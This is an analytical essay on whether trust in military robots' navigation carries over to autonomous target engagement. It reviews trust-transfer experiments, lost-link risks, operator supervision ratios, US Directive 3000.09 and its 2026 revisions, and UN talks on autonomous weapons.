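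Mezzacappa and colleagues came to doubt some of their questions because they had not clearly separated semi-autonomous from fully autonomous weapons. They recommend asking soldiers about specific functions of a specific weapon after the soldiers have used it or at least seen it demonstrated. This would reduce guesswork, though a soldier who has only fired the weapon on a range would still have to imagine using it near civilians or his own squad.

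## Whether trust in navigation carries over to target engagement

In surveys, many soldiers say they would let a robot scout or carry supplies but would not let it fire on its own. After months with a robot that drives well, they might become more willing to let it fire. They might also delegate more for reasons that have little to do with trust. Once an army accepts one step in autonomy, the next may seem normal, and a robot that drives itself may go where no operator can contact it to approve a shot. These explanations call for different remedies, since teaching soldiers to judge reliability better would not solve the problem of a jammed radio link.

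### Experiments on how trust spreads

People may judge a whole automated system as one thing or judge each part separately. Lee and See call these low and high functional specificity, and the terms in later experiments are system-wide trust and component-specific trust. Lopez (2022), in *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, writes that it is unresolved which applies to people who use several automated functions at once.

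Keller and Rice (2009), in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, had 36 people monitor two gauges during a tracking task that simulated flying a drone. Each gauge had an automated aid, and the two aids differed in reliability. Participants appeared to combine their experience of both aids into a single estimate. However, Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016) point out in *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* that with only two gauges, the worse aid made up half the system.

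In later experiments, the unreliable aid was a smaller share of the aids people used. *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Geels, Rice and colleagues, 2011) used four gauges, with aids that were right either 70 or 100 percent of the time. Information and feedback about the aids improved performance, but people still treated the aids largely as one unit. *Using System-Wide Trust Theory to Reveal the Contagion Effects* (Geels-Blair, Rice and Schwark, 2013) used eight gauges. One aid was 70 percent reliable and the other seven were perfect, yet the unreliable aid still lowered people's trust in the other seven. *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice, 2013) describes the same design and reports that false alarms spread more distrust than missed faults did.

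All of these aids did the same job, so someone who saw one of the eight fail had some reason to suspect the others. Steering round a ditch and recognising an enemy are different jobs. Rice and colleagues studied a closer case, different functions of one vehicle. They had 94 Americans imagine a flight, and for some of them the oxygen masks dropped by mistake. Those who imagined the failure also reported less trust in the autopilot, the flaps and the landing gear. Another 120 people reacted similarly to a rental car with a faulty low-fuel light. These failures were imagined, and some of the spread of distrust was reasonable, since a faulty warning light may mean that the rental company maintains its cars badly.

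*Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration* (Shaw, 2022) reports an experiment with a more military setting. In it, 161 students supervised four simulated drones that flew to their targets without help. Software then labelled the vehicle in each photograph as enemy or friendly, and students could accept the label or look at the photograph for up to 2.5 seconds. In one condition, one drone's labels were right only 70 percent of the time, while the other three drones made no mistakes. Students given no accuracy figures or feedback trusted all four about equally. Those given them matched their trust better to each drone, but the faulty drone still affected their performance with the others. *Application of a System-Wide Trust Strategy when Supervising Multiple Autonomous Agents* (Walliser, de Visser and Shaw, 2016), which apparently describes the same experiment, adds that students with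 a faulty drone checked more labels and spent longer on them.

The drones' navigation worked throughout Shaw's experiment, and errors in target recognition lowered students' trust in it. The results therefore cannot show whether students would have checked fewer photographs after a series of smooth flights.

### Fighter pilots and a lagging drone

Mator and Piper's *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems* describes an experiment in which US fighter pilots each oversaw four uncrewed aircraft from a cockpit simulator through six scenarios. In four of the scenarios, one aircraft fell behind in formation and then corrected itself. At the end of every scenario, the pilot chose one of the four aircraft to strike a high-value ground target.

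*Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024) reports that an unreliable aircraft did not significantly lower 13 pilots' trust in the reliable ones, which contradicts the student experiments. A study of 13 people could easily miss a modest effect. Joseph Lyons, who led the study, warned that the sample was small and that others needed to repeat the work.

The published finding concerns distrust spreading from one aircraft to another. For an armed robot, it would be more useful to know whether pilots avoided giving the strike to the aircraft that had lagged, but Dolan does not report their choices. Even a clear pattern would be hard to interpret, because pilots lost nothing by passing over the lagging aircraft when three others were available. The mission had also already set the target, and choosing which machine carries out an attack delegates much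 less than letting the machine choose whom to attack.

### Whether success spreads as well as failure

Most of these experiments studied distrust. Trust could carry over differently when a soldier hands over targeting to a robot because it drives well.

In *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, Soh, Xie and colleagues (2018) tested whether trust carries over between tasks in both directions, with 32 people recruited through a university. In one half of the study, a real household robot picked up objects or found its way around a room. In the other, a simulated car parked or drove through junctions. Each participant watched the robot or car succeed at two tasks or fail at two, then rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted it to do other tasks.

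Trust also changed for other kinds of task, but by less. With the household robot, people's trust in a new task differed from their trust in the one they had observed by 0.28 points on average if the tasks were of the same kind, and by 1.78 if one was navigation and the other was handling objects. People who had watched the car succeed at a hard task tended to trust it with easier ones, but success at an easy task did not carry over as well to harder ones. If soldiers regard identifying an enemy as harder than following a track, these results suggest that a good driving record would raise their trust in targeting only a little.

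Soh and colleagues also asked participants how much they trusted the robot in general. This general trust correlated at 0.93 to 0.94 with trust in tasks of the same kind and difficulty as those observed, but only at 0.5 to 0.6 with trust in a different kind of task. Squaring these correlations shows that general trust shares about 87 percent of its variation with the first rating and 25 to 36 percent with the second. An army that asked soldiers only whether they trusted "the robot" would therefore learn little about whether they trusted its target recognition.

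*Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks* (2019) adds that participants who made simulated choices about delegating an unfamiliar task to a robot considered what it could do and what it was trying to do, as well as how much they trusted it overall. An operator may be sure that an armed robot can reach a house and still have no idea what it will treat as a threat when it gets there.

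More recent evidence comes from software rather than robots. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 people use one simulated AI system to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about images. Its accuracy differed between tasks. When people's belief in its accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task, their starting belief for the next was 3 to 4 points higher. They then revised that belief at about half the rate the evidence justified. Some of the link between tasks may reflect stable differences between people, since more trusting people also started out more optimistic.

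If the same proportions held for robots, a soldier whose belief in the navigation rose from 50 to 90 would start with 12 to 16 points more belief in the targeting. Being slow to revise that belief would matter more with robots than with grammar checking, because a unit may see hundreds of trips for every shot. But the proportions may not hold, because people checking grammar risk very little and soldiers have strong prior views about robots that shoot.

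Some carry-over is therefore plausible, though probably less than between two driving tasks. None of these experiments tested for it directly. A direct test would give every soldier a robot with the same target recognition, but half the robots would navigate well and half poorly. Researchers would then count how often each group of soldiers accepted a target without checking it.

### How accepted steps become normal

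Armies can delegate more functions to robots even if soldiers' trust in them doesn't grow. Once an automated function has a budget, a manual and a training course, planners may compare the next proposal with current practice instead of with full human control, so each step looks small.

*Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) examines automated and autonomous features in 28 air defence systems, along with well-known failures such as the shooting down of an Iran Air airliner. In Bode's (2021) summary, decades of developing, testing and using these systems have gradually reduced meaningful human control in specific situations. An operator still sits at the console but may have only seconds to judge what the software presents. Drone Wars UK's *Meaning-less human control* (2021) cites an estimate that 89 states operate air defences.

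An article on the website E-International Relations extends the argument to norms, or shared standards of what is appropriate. It argues that small changes in practice are likely to change the norms on using force, even if no government announces a new policy. In *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, for the British Parliament, Watts recommended that the government acknowledge how widely armed forces already use weapons with automated and autonomous functions. Officials who treat these weapons as a matter for the future may overlook the precedents that existing ones have set.

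These precedents may not be a good guide to what will happen with ground robots. Navies and air forces automated air defence largely because missiles arrive too fast for people to respond, a problem that a robot watching a street rarely faces. The failures are also ambiguous evidence about delegating decisions to machines. In 1988, the captain of the American cruiser that shot down the Iran Air flight authorised the launch himself, so the machine did not decide alone. The case does support the concern about weak human control, because it shows how badly a person can decide when relying on a complex system.

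Acceptance can also be withdrawn. Armies had used anti-personnel mines for generations when most states agreed to ban them under a 1997 treaty. Finland, Poland and the Baltic states have since left the treaty. Norms on a weapon that its victims trigger have therefore moved in both directions, so what armies accept today is a poor guide to what they will accept next.

*The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* describes weapons completely beyond human control as largely a conceptual possibility, not a military reality. This usefully corrects alarming predictions but does not refute Bode and Watts, who argue that control can weaken while a person remains present. Loitering munitions, for example, are drones that circle until they find something to attack. According to *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, people usually approve these attacks, but some of the weapons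 appear able to apply force without approval. Switching such a weapon to attack without approval might require only a different setting or order.

The larger difficulty is that air defence started with partly automated engagement, not with machines that drove themselves, and then automated engagement further. Good navigation could still affect engagement through staffing, even if it made nobody more confident in the targeting. The US Army hopes to have one person control twelve robots, which depends on the robots mostly driving themselves. Suppose each robot asks for permission to fire once every five minutes and a careful answer takes 30 seconds. Four robots would need two minutes of the operator's attention in every five, but twelve would need six. The operator would have to answer less carefully or leave some requests unanswered, and the commander might then propose dropping the requests.

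### When nobody can approve the shot

A teleoperated robot usually stops when it loses its link, so it encounters few new targets. A robot that can navigate without the link may pass people for an hour while nobody is watching. If it is armed and needs approval for each shot, it cannot fire during that hour, and a unit under attack may see this as a defect.

iRobot's plans already contained this gap. Dyer, in *If robots could talk on the network, what would they say?*, expected communications to matter less for driving as robots became more autonomous, and more for sharing data. He also expected that robots might apply force "with human approval", and that people would still have to understand the situation. Driving would no longer depend on a constant link, but approval would. His slides assumed that good networks would be available, which is a doubtful assumption in a war with heavy jamming.

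In *Military Robot Development*, Helen Greiner, a co-founder of iRobot, argued that robots would become more autonomous because an enemy would disrupt communications. The same slides list reasons to use robots on dangerous missions, including that they can get closer, check for non-combatants, shoot second and wait for a commander to sign off. A commander needs a communications link to sign off, but a robot can shoot second without one. This partly relieves the pressure for more autonomy, because a robot with nobody inside can be allowed to take the first hit. It helps less if the robot is protecting soldiers who cannot take that risk.

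A simple calculation separates this pressure from trust. Suppose a commander believes that the software would choose the right target 80 percent of the time. He counts a correct shot as a gain of 1 and a wrong one as a loss of 5. Letting the robot fire is then worth

0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2,

so he prefers to hold fire, which costs nothing. Now suppose the link fails while the robot is covering a squad, and holding fire would cost 0.5. Letting it fire has become the less bad option, although he trusts the software exactly as much as before. The numbers are invented, and the calculation describes a temptation, not a legal justification for an attack.

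If operators delegate more under jamming while their estimate of the software's accuracy stays the same, the lost link is the better explanation. Trust in the robot's navigation has probably carried over to target engagement if they delegate more after a month of good driving, even with a perfect link. Asking operators only whether they would let the robot fire would not distinguish these cases.

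Ukraine is now under pressure to automate part of target engagement. UNIAN reports that Danylo Tsvok, who heads the Defence Ministry's AI centre, considers it crucial that equipment can operate under intense electronic warfare and believes AI could automate part of the chain of engagement. He also said the aim was effectiveness, not complete autonomy. His reasons, jamming and a larger enemy, don't depend on whether soldiers trust supply robots.

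The pressure to delegate firing decisions applies to few missions so far, because most Ukrainian ground robots carry supplies or casualties, and no one needs to approve a shot when one of these loses its link. A unit can also reduce the pressure by running a fibre-optic cable, flying a relay drone or keeping armed robots where the link is dependable.

### Weapons that engaged before robots could drive

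Machines that fired by themselves often came before machines that found their own way, which suggests that engagement does not normally follow navigation. A pressure mine does not move, but it explodes under whoever steps on it. In 1980 the US Navy began to fit ships with Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that can detect an incoming missile and fire at it automatically. In 2004, operators still controlled the US military's deployed robots remotely.

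The order was different for some flying weapons. In 1944 Germany launched V-1 flying bombs that held their course on an autopilot and came down after a set distance. They steered themselves, but people had chosen the target area. Comparing several kinds of machine shows how loosely the two functions are connected:

| Machine | Who or what steers it | Who or what selects the target |
|---|---|---|
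| Pressure mine | Nothing, as it stays where someone laid it | The trigger, which responds to weight |
| Phalanx in automatic mode | The ship's crew | Software, within limits the crew sets |
| V-1 flying bomb | An autopilot | People, before launch |
| Small attack drone with terminal guidance | A pilot, then software for the final approach | The pilot |
| Lava regiment's supply robot | Software, with an operator for 7 percent of the route | Not applicable, as its task was delivery |

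Terminal guidance on small Ukrainian attack drones is a more recent example. Pilots fly most of these drones by hand, using video from an onboard camera. Jamming often cuts the link just before impact, when the drone is low and close to the enemy. By 2024, pilots of some drones could mark a target on the video and have software steer the final approach, even if the link failed. A pilot still had to fly these drones to the area, so the final approach was automated before navigation was.

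This order did not hold for all Ukrainian drones. Long-range attack drones were already flying to stored coordinates without a pilot steering them. Where the order did hold, software took over part of the attack before it took over the journey, but the pilot still selected the target. Terminal guidance alone therefore does not make a drone an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition.

Ground robots went through a similar sequence in 2026. War on the Rocks reports that in July an uncrewed boat landed an armed robot on Kinburn Spit, a strip of land on the Black Sea, where it engaged targets with a remotely operated machine gun and an AI-assisted targeting system. The Lava regiment reported its largely self-driven supply run in October. If Censor.NET was right to call that run the first of its kind in combat, AI-assisted targeting reached the battlefield before navigation over a long route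 did. "Remotely operated" suggests that a person still controlled the gun, but War on the Rocks does not report who approved each shot.

These cases show that armies can let a machine engage targets without first learning to trust its driving, though trust in driving could still make some later decisions easier. A sailor's acceptance of Phalanx against missiles is also little evidence of whether an infantryman would accept a robot that chooses which people to shoot.

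### What a driving record leaves untested

Soldiers who trust a robot to engage targets because it navigates well would be relying on the wrong evidence. A long run without navigation failures shows only that navigation probably fails rarely under the conditions of those trips.

Navigation and target engagement have different goals even when they use the same camera. A robot following a track should avoid an enemy soldier, a farmer and a man with his hands up alike, so it could complete a thousand trips without having to tell them apart. An armed robot that selects its own targets has to distinguish between them every time it selects one.

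Surrender is especially hard to recognise because it depends on conduct and context. A man with raised hands may be surrendering or climbing over a wall, and a wounded fighter may be unable to raise his hands. Surrenders are also rare compared with ordinary driving, so developers have fewer examples for training and testing. Weighing civilian harm is a different problem, because someone has to compare the harm an attack would probably cause with the military advantage expected from it. That advantage depends on the commander's plan and can't be measured by a sensor, and two careful officers may disagree about it.

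Navigation errors are also easier to detect than targeting errors. A unit knows within hours whether its robot has arrived, but it may never find out who a strike killed, so it can record a mistaken strike as a success. Targeting errors can also do more harm. A driving error may destroy a robot or delay supplies, and stopping is often a safe response to doubt, whereas a wrong shot can kill someone, which the operator cannot undo.

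An adversary will try to defeat navigation and target recognition in different ways. To stop a supply robot, he can jam its signal, mine the road or blow up a bridge. To mislead target-recognition software, he can use decoys, hide weapons or dress fighters as civilians. He has little reason to do this until the software begins choosing targets, so a record from before then won't show how it handles deliberate deception. Civilians, meanwhile, may not know what behaviour the software treats as threatening.

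A robot's driving record is somewhat relevant to whether it should be armed, because driving and aiming rely on some of the same parts. If the robot misjudges its position by thirty metres, it may also misplace a target by thirty metres. A dirty lens, an overheating computer or poor maintenance can impair both driving and aiming. Repeated navigation failures can therefore be a good reason to keep a weapon off a robot. Good navigation shows at most that the shared parts work, and does not test the robot's judgement about people.

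## Supervision and rules for robots that act alone

Armies cannot use a robot's good driving record to decide whether it should choose targets, so they need other ways to control what it does when nobody is steering. A supervisor needs enough time and information to step in, and the robot needs limits that still apply when the supervisor can't reach it.

### From driving one robot to supervising several

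Unlike a driver, who corrects the robot continuously, a supervisor has to judge repeatedly whether it needs him, often from only a few seconds of video. Before he can help, the supervisor has to work out where the robot is, what it was trying to do and why it stopped. With several robots, he also has to choose which one to help first.

Neglect tolerance is how long an operator can safely leave a robot before its performance falls below an acceptable level. The length of that period is the neglect time. The interaction time is how long he then needs to get the robot working properly again. Together they give an estimate of how many robots one person can handle, known as fan-out:

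robots per operator = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose a robot can drive for twelve minutes before it needs three minutes of help. After helping the first robot, the operator has twelve minutes to help four others before it needs him again. The formula gives 12/3 + 1 = 5 robots.

This is an upper limit, because it assumes that the robots need help one after another and that the operator loses no time between them. If the operator needs an extra minute to understand each robot's situation, the interaction time rises to four minutes and the fan-out falls to four. Such delays can be significant. The vehicle at Fort Bliss stood still for almost half a minute on one detour when soldiers took over by joystick. The limit also depends on the terrain. If the same robot needs three minutes of help after every three minutes of driving in a ruined town, one person can handle only two robots.

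Neglect tolerance also depends on which function the operator leaves unattended. A supply robot that stops in a ditch may sit there for ten minutes without harm. If software on an armed robot can open fire, the operator may be able to neglect it safely for only the few seconds before it could shoot the wrong person. A staffing ratio that works for navigation therefore does not show how many armed robots one person can supervise.

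### When several robots need help at once

Robots do not wait for their turn to get into trouble. Assume that each robot has a 7 percent chance of needing help at any given moment. (The Lava regiment's operator drove 7 percent of the supply route, but that was a share of the distance on a single run, so it cannot supply this probability.) If *n* robots get into trouble independently, the chance that two or more need help at once is

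1 − 0.93ⁿ − n × 0.07 × 0.93ⁿ⁻¹.

The calculation subtracts the chance that no robot needs help and the chance that exactly one does.

| Robots | Chance that two or more need help at once |
|---|---|
| 5 | 4% |
| 10 | 15% |
| 12 | 20% |
| 14 | 26% |

The US Army hoped that one person would control twelve robots by 2035. The fan-out formula gives a maximum of fourteen for robots that need help 7 percent of the time, because each robot's neglect time is about 13 times its interaction time. An operator with fourteen robots would have almost no time to spare, and at least one robot would be waiting for help about a quarter of the time. The real share would be higher, since a waiting robot still needs help while others get into trouble.

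Jamming can affect every robot in an area at once, so the robots' problems are not always independent. Suppose jamming accounts for two of the seven percentage points and always hits all five robots in a group. Each robot still needs help 7 percent of the time, and two or more still need it together about 4 percent of the time. But all five need help together at least 2 percent of the time, compared with about one moment in 600,000 if their problems were independent.

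The operator also can't help the robots while the radio is jammed. When the link returns, he may find five stopped robots. If each takes two minutes to help, the last one waits eight minutes. A unit that plans its staffing around average demand will be short of people during an attack, when the enemy is most likely to be jamming. It could keep a second operator in reserve, or use only robots that can wait safely or return by themselves. Neither solution makes it safe for a robot to select targets while it is cut off.

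### Measures that could help supervisors

A display can help the operator tell a planned turn from a fault by showing what the robot is about to do and why, such as "link lost, returning to the last point with a signal". Experiments only partly support such displays. Fuller explanations did little for trust in the Army's simulated squad robot, but the success estimates that Conlon and colleagues tested changed how much people drove the robot themselves. The evidence is therefore somewhat better for displaying how likely the robot is to succeed than for displaying its reasoning.

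Crews can rehearse takeovers in a realistic drill, where the operator would do something else for ten minutes, then take control of a moving robot, get it past an obstacle and hand control back. The evidence that such rehearsals help is indirect. Experienced operators in the simulated tunnels intervened more effectively than novices, but they may have learned this in many ways besides practising takeovers. Rehearsals still require few resources, and a unit that times them can use its own interaction time in the fan-out formula.

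Training should also include failures, so that soldiers don't see them for the first time under fire. An instructor can cut the link, park a truck across the recorded path or feed the robot a false position. Some pauses in training should be harmless, like those from which the two Brisbane operators learned to leave their robots alone. If every pause in a course led to a failure, soldiers could learn to step in at every pause. But two operators' impressions are not enough to show that crews trained with failures supervise better than other crews.

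Without a log of interventions, a unit can only guess at a robot's neglect time. Suppose a log covers 20 hours of driving by one robot and contains 40 interventions averaging two minutes. The operator was helping for 80 minutes, which leaves an average of 28 minutes between interventions and gives a fan-out of 15. The log should also record when each intervention began. If most of them happened during two hours of jamming, the average wouldn't show how often a whole group of robots might need help at once. The log should also include the operator's reason for each intervention, because a nervous operator can make a robot look less capable than it is.

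The evidence is stronger for retesting after a software change. At Fort Indiantown Gap, success rates differed widely between versions of the route-planning software, so one version's success rate could be a very poor guide to the next version's. The tests also have to include real terrain, because the simulator there greatly overestimated performance.

Pentagon software rules that took effect on 8 September 2026 add an earlier check. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that a person must review and approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function, and that developers must treat AI-generated code as unverified. Reviewers may catch an error in the code, but they won't learn whether the vehicle now mistakes a pond for a road.

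Finally, an army can approve each function separately. It could clear a robot to follow waypoints in open country, then require different tests before letting it return through a town, recognise targets or fire. The reasoning is based on how these functions differ, not on a comparison of approval systems. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, goes further and argues that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. On that view, approving a robot would not also approve targeting software connected to it later.

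Testers have to assess a robot's functions together as well as separately, because separate approvals can miss problems that arise when the functions interact. One team might approve the robot's ability to continue its route after losing its link to the operator, while another might approve its gun on the assumption that an operator is watching. If the link failed, the robot could then carry a live weapon past people with nobody watching.

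### What the US directive requires

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The revised text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that this phrase has lacked a clear definition. The phrase does not require a person to approve every shot, because the directive also sets out how officials can approve weapons that select and engage targets without further intervention. A commander may exercise judgment earlier, by deciding where, when and against what to use the weapon.

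The strictest procedure is a senior review. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon before formal development, and a slightly different group of three must approve it again before troops use it. Whether a robot needs this review depends on how it engages targets and not on how well it drives:

| Robot | Senior review under the 2023 text |
|---|---|
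| Unarmed supply robot that drives itself | No, because the directive does not cover unarmed platforms |
| Self-driving robot that fires only at targets an operator has selected | No |
| Robot that selects and fires at attacking drones to defend itself, under an operator's supervision | No |
| Robot that selects and fires at people | Yes |

Armed robots that are exempt from senior review still go through the ordinary procedures for approving weapons. The self-defence exemption, which covers uncrewed vehicles, was one of the changes made in 2023. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that it had made an armed version of Spot easier to develop. The exemption applies only to "materiel" targets, meaning equipment and not people. A small drone clearly qualifies, but it is much less clear whether a truck with a driver inside does.

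The directive already includes several of the measures described above. The operator's display must show the system's status and make clear which actions the person performs and which the machine performs. The services must certify that operators have been trained and review that training to make sure they understand the system's limits in realistic conditions, including enemy action. An approved autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if changes to its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures take it outside the earlier approval.

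Smaller software changes lead to new tests instead. Testers must check that a change has not weakened critical safety features, and the Pentagon's testing office can order extra tests of any new "operating state". It may also require tests of the whole system if the change affects how the weapon moves from one state to another. For example, changing a lost-link setting from "stop" to "continue the mission" may take one line of code, but it creates a new route from supervised to unsupervised operation.

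The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) called on the Pentagon to limit these waivers and make its reviews transparent. Congress has since enacted a provision on notification of waivers (AGORA, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*). Notification can reveal how often officials waive the review, but it does not stop them from doing so.

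### When an armed robot loses its link

The 2012 version of the Department of Defense directive explicitly required designers to ensure that semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms would not select and engage new targets by themselves if communications were "degraded or lost". Semi-autonomous weapons are meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected.

The 2023 text has no equivalent sentence, but its definitions lead to a similar result in most cases. After the link fails, a semi-autonomous weapon may track a target, time its shot or home in, provided an operator has already selected that target. A weapon designed to choose a new target after losing the link has an autonomous mode and needs a senior review unless an exemption applies.

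The older rule nevertheless gave engineers something specific to build and test. Under the 2023 text, they have to rely on broader duties. They must minimise the probability and consequences of failures, which the directive defines to include jamming and degraded communications. A weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits its commander intended must end the engagement or get more input from an operator. Without a link, it can only end the engagement. But a weapon may lose its link while still within all those limits, and the directive does not expressly require it to stop then.

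A ban on selecting new targets also doesn't guarantee that the operator can cancel an attack on a target already selected. Suppose an operator selects a parked military vehicle and the link fails ten seconds later. A group of children then walks up to the vehicle. The robot can fire without selecting a new target, even though the operator would have called off the attack if he had seen the children.

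One safeguard would be to have the robot's permission to fire expire. For example, if the robot lost contact for more than five seconds before firing, it would have to get permission again. This would not help with a missile already in flight, and an enemy could stop the robot from firing by jamming it. A commander would have to accept that risk to keep the ability to cancel the shot.

The exemption for self-defence has the same weakness. An "operator-supervised" weapon is designed to let an operator stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. An operator whose link is jammed cannot do this, yet the directive does not specify whether the robot must then switch its gun off. Switching it off would leave the robot defenceless against drones, but leaving it on would mean that a system approved as supervised was operating without supervision. A reviewer should therefore ask how the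 weapon, as well as the vehicle, behaves when the link is lost, since a robot that drives home safely may still be able to fire on the way.

### Changes to the American rules

In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed the directive's January 2023 revision as the latest. On 5 June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. In July, Just Security described the update as pending and argued that it should tighten definitions, because people often confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised". The 2023 requirements therefore show how the Pentagon has approached the problem, but an officer approving a weapon now would need to check them against any later version.

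Congress may also put some of the rules into law. On 10 June, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill, not yet law, that would require autonomous weapons to let humans supervise them and intervene in or end an engagement. The weapons would also need fail-safes for manual control, adequate monitoring data for their operators, and records of the data and logic behind target selection. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft largely endorses the Pentagon's adoption of such weapons and urges it to "maximize uses" of them.

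The draft would create a central repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This could be more useful than logs that stay with each unit, because a fault that one platoon sees once may have happened in ten others. Near misses are especially useful for studying rare errors. If a robot aims at a farmer and an operator stops it, nobody is hurt, but the event provides more information about the targeting software than hundreds of uneventful patrols.

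The bill would also make the Pentagon's operational testing office responsible for checking that the weapons work in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt. In its budget request, the Pentagon proposed cutting that office's funding by two-thirds. The requirement would do little good if the office lacked the people and test ranges to carry it out.

### Speed and strict approval

Each month spent reviewing a robot can lead to deaths if soldiers keep doing a job that the robot could do. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made a broader version of this argument in September 2026, when he announced a new command for autonomous warfare and said that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it", according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. If the process is slow, reviewers can also approve a robot for conditions that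 no longer exist, because the enemy has since changed its jamming.

Hegseth applied the argument to counter-drone weapons in a memorandum he signed on 28 September. It requires officials to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Legal reviews should generally take ten days once the reviewers have the necessary information. A service may not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk, according to the Pentagon announcement reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth had issued a corrected version by 10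 November.

The memorandum does not cover ground robots in general, but its logic could easily apply to them. Much of it is compatible with careful testing, since repeating an identical test for a second service wastes time, and the memorandum allows interim approval only when testing points to low or manageable risk. Deciding what counts as a material change is difficult. Earlier results may still apply when a supply robot moves from one desert to another, but they may not if it moves into a city where signals are jammed or its software receives a new target-recognition model.

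Whether a review is worth the delay depends on the function being reviewed. Suppose a robot would save two soldiers' lives a month and a review takes three months, so that six soldiers die who would have lived without the delay. If the review has a 10 percent chance of finding and fixing a serious fault, the delay saves lives overall only if that fault would have killed more than 60 people. A slow supply robot seems unlikely to do that much harm. Target-selection software on thousands of armed robots might, because every copy has the same fault. This rough calculation uses invented numbers and leaves out the legal duty to avoid unlawful attacks, which an army can't set aside to deploy robots sooner.

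The case for speed is therefore strong for unarmed navigation and much weaker for autonomous targeting. With separate approvals, soldiers could start using the supply robot while the review of a proposed weapon continued. The existing directive also leaves considerable room for speed because it exempts some defensive weapons, allows urgent waivers and requires risk to be acceptable rather than as low as possible.

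Some evidence also suggests that the Pentagon's safeguards are weaker in practice than on paper. The Government Accountability Office, the congressional watchdog, surveyed ten officials responsible for ten military AI projects and published the results on 14 October 2026. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor their project continuously after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The ten projects are a small share of more than 300, not all were weapons, and some were at an early stage. Even so, the answers suggest that excessive checking may not be the only problem.

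The same report found that the division that helps teach the Pentagon's AI guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorised positions by February. Officials told the watchdog better access to such expertise would help them follow the guidelines. Hiring more specialists might therefore make projects safer and faster, though the survey did not measure how long reviews took or what caused delays.

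In an October letter about the Pentagon's new approach to buying autonomous systems, two officials wrote that it would use competitions, exercises and combat performance to decide which systems to expand and which to cut, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. Combat provides conditions that a test range can't, including an enemy who is trying to defeat the robot. Judging robots by their performance in combat suits navigation much better than target selection, where errors are harder to detect and people near the robot suffer the consequences.

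### Policy outside the United States

Britain's 2022 policy on military AI, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can mean supervision in real time or limits that people set beforehand. If the link fails, supervision ends, but a robot can still stay within a boundary or time limit stored on board, as long as it can determine its position. Spoofing could defeat the boundary by giving the robot a false position inside it.

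No treaty yet deals specifically with autonomous weapons. States have discussed them for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN agreement that restricts weapons such as incendiaries and blinding lasers. At the convention's Seventh Review Conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, the participating states gave a group of government experts two years to develop an international instrument and recommend its legal form, including whether it should become a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

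UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument remained open. The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed on an immediate mandate to negotiate one. The decision moves states from discussing the subject to drafting a text but doesn't commit them to being bound by it.

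The ICRC wants states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Such rules would apply to a robot that selected people to shoot after losing contact with its operator, even if it returned to base reliably, but not to the navigation of an unarmed supply robot.

In October, 163 states had backed a resolution in a committee of the UN General Assembly that called for negotiations on an instrument. But the convention in Geneva works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. States that want a binding treaty sooner could negotiate one elsewhere, as supporters of the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines did. They would then have to decide whether a stronger treaty was worth having without the countries building the most capable armed robots.
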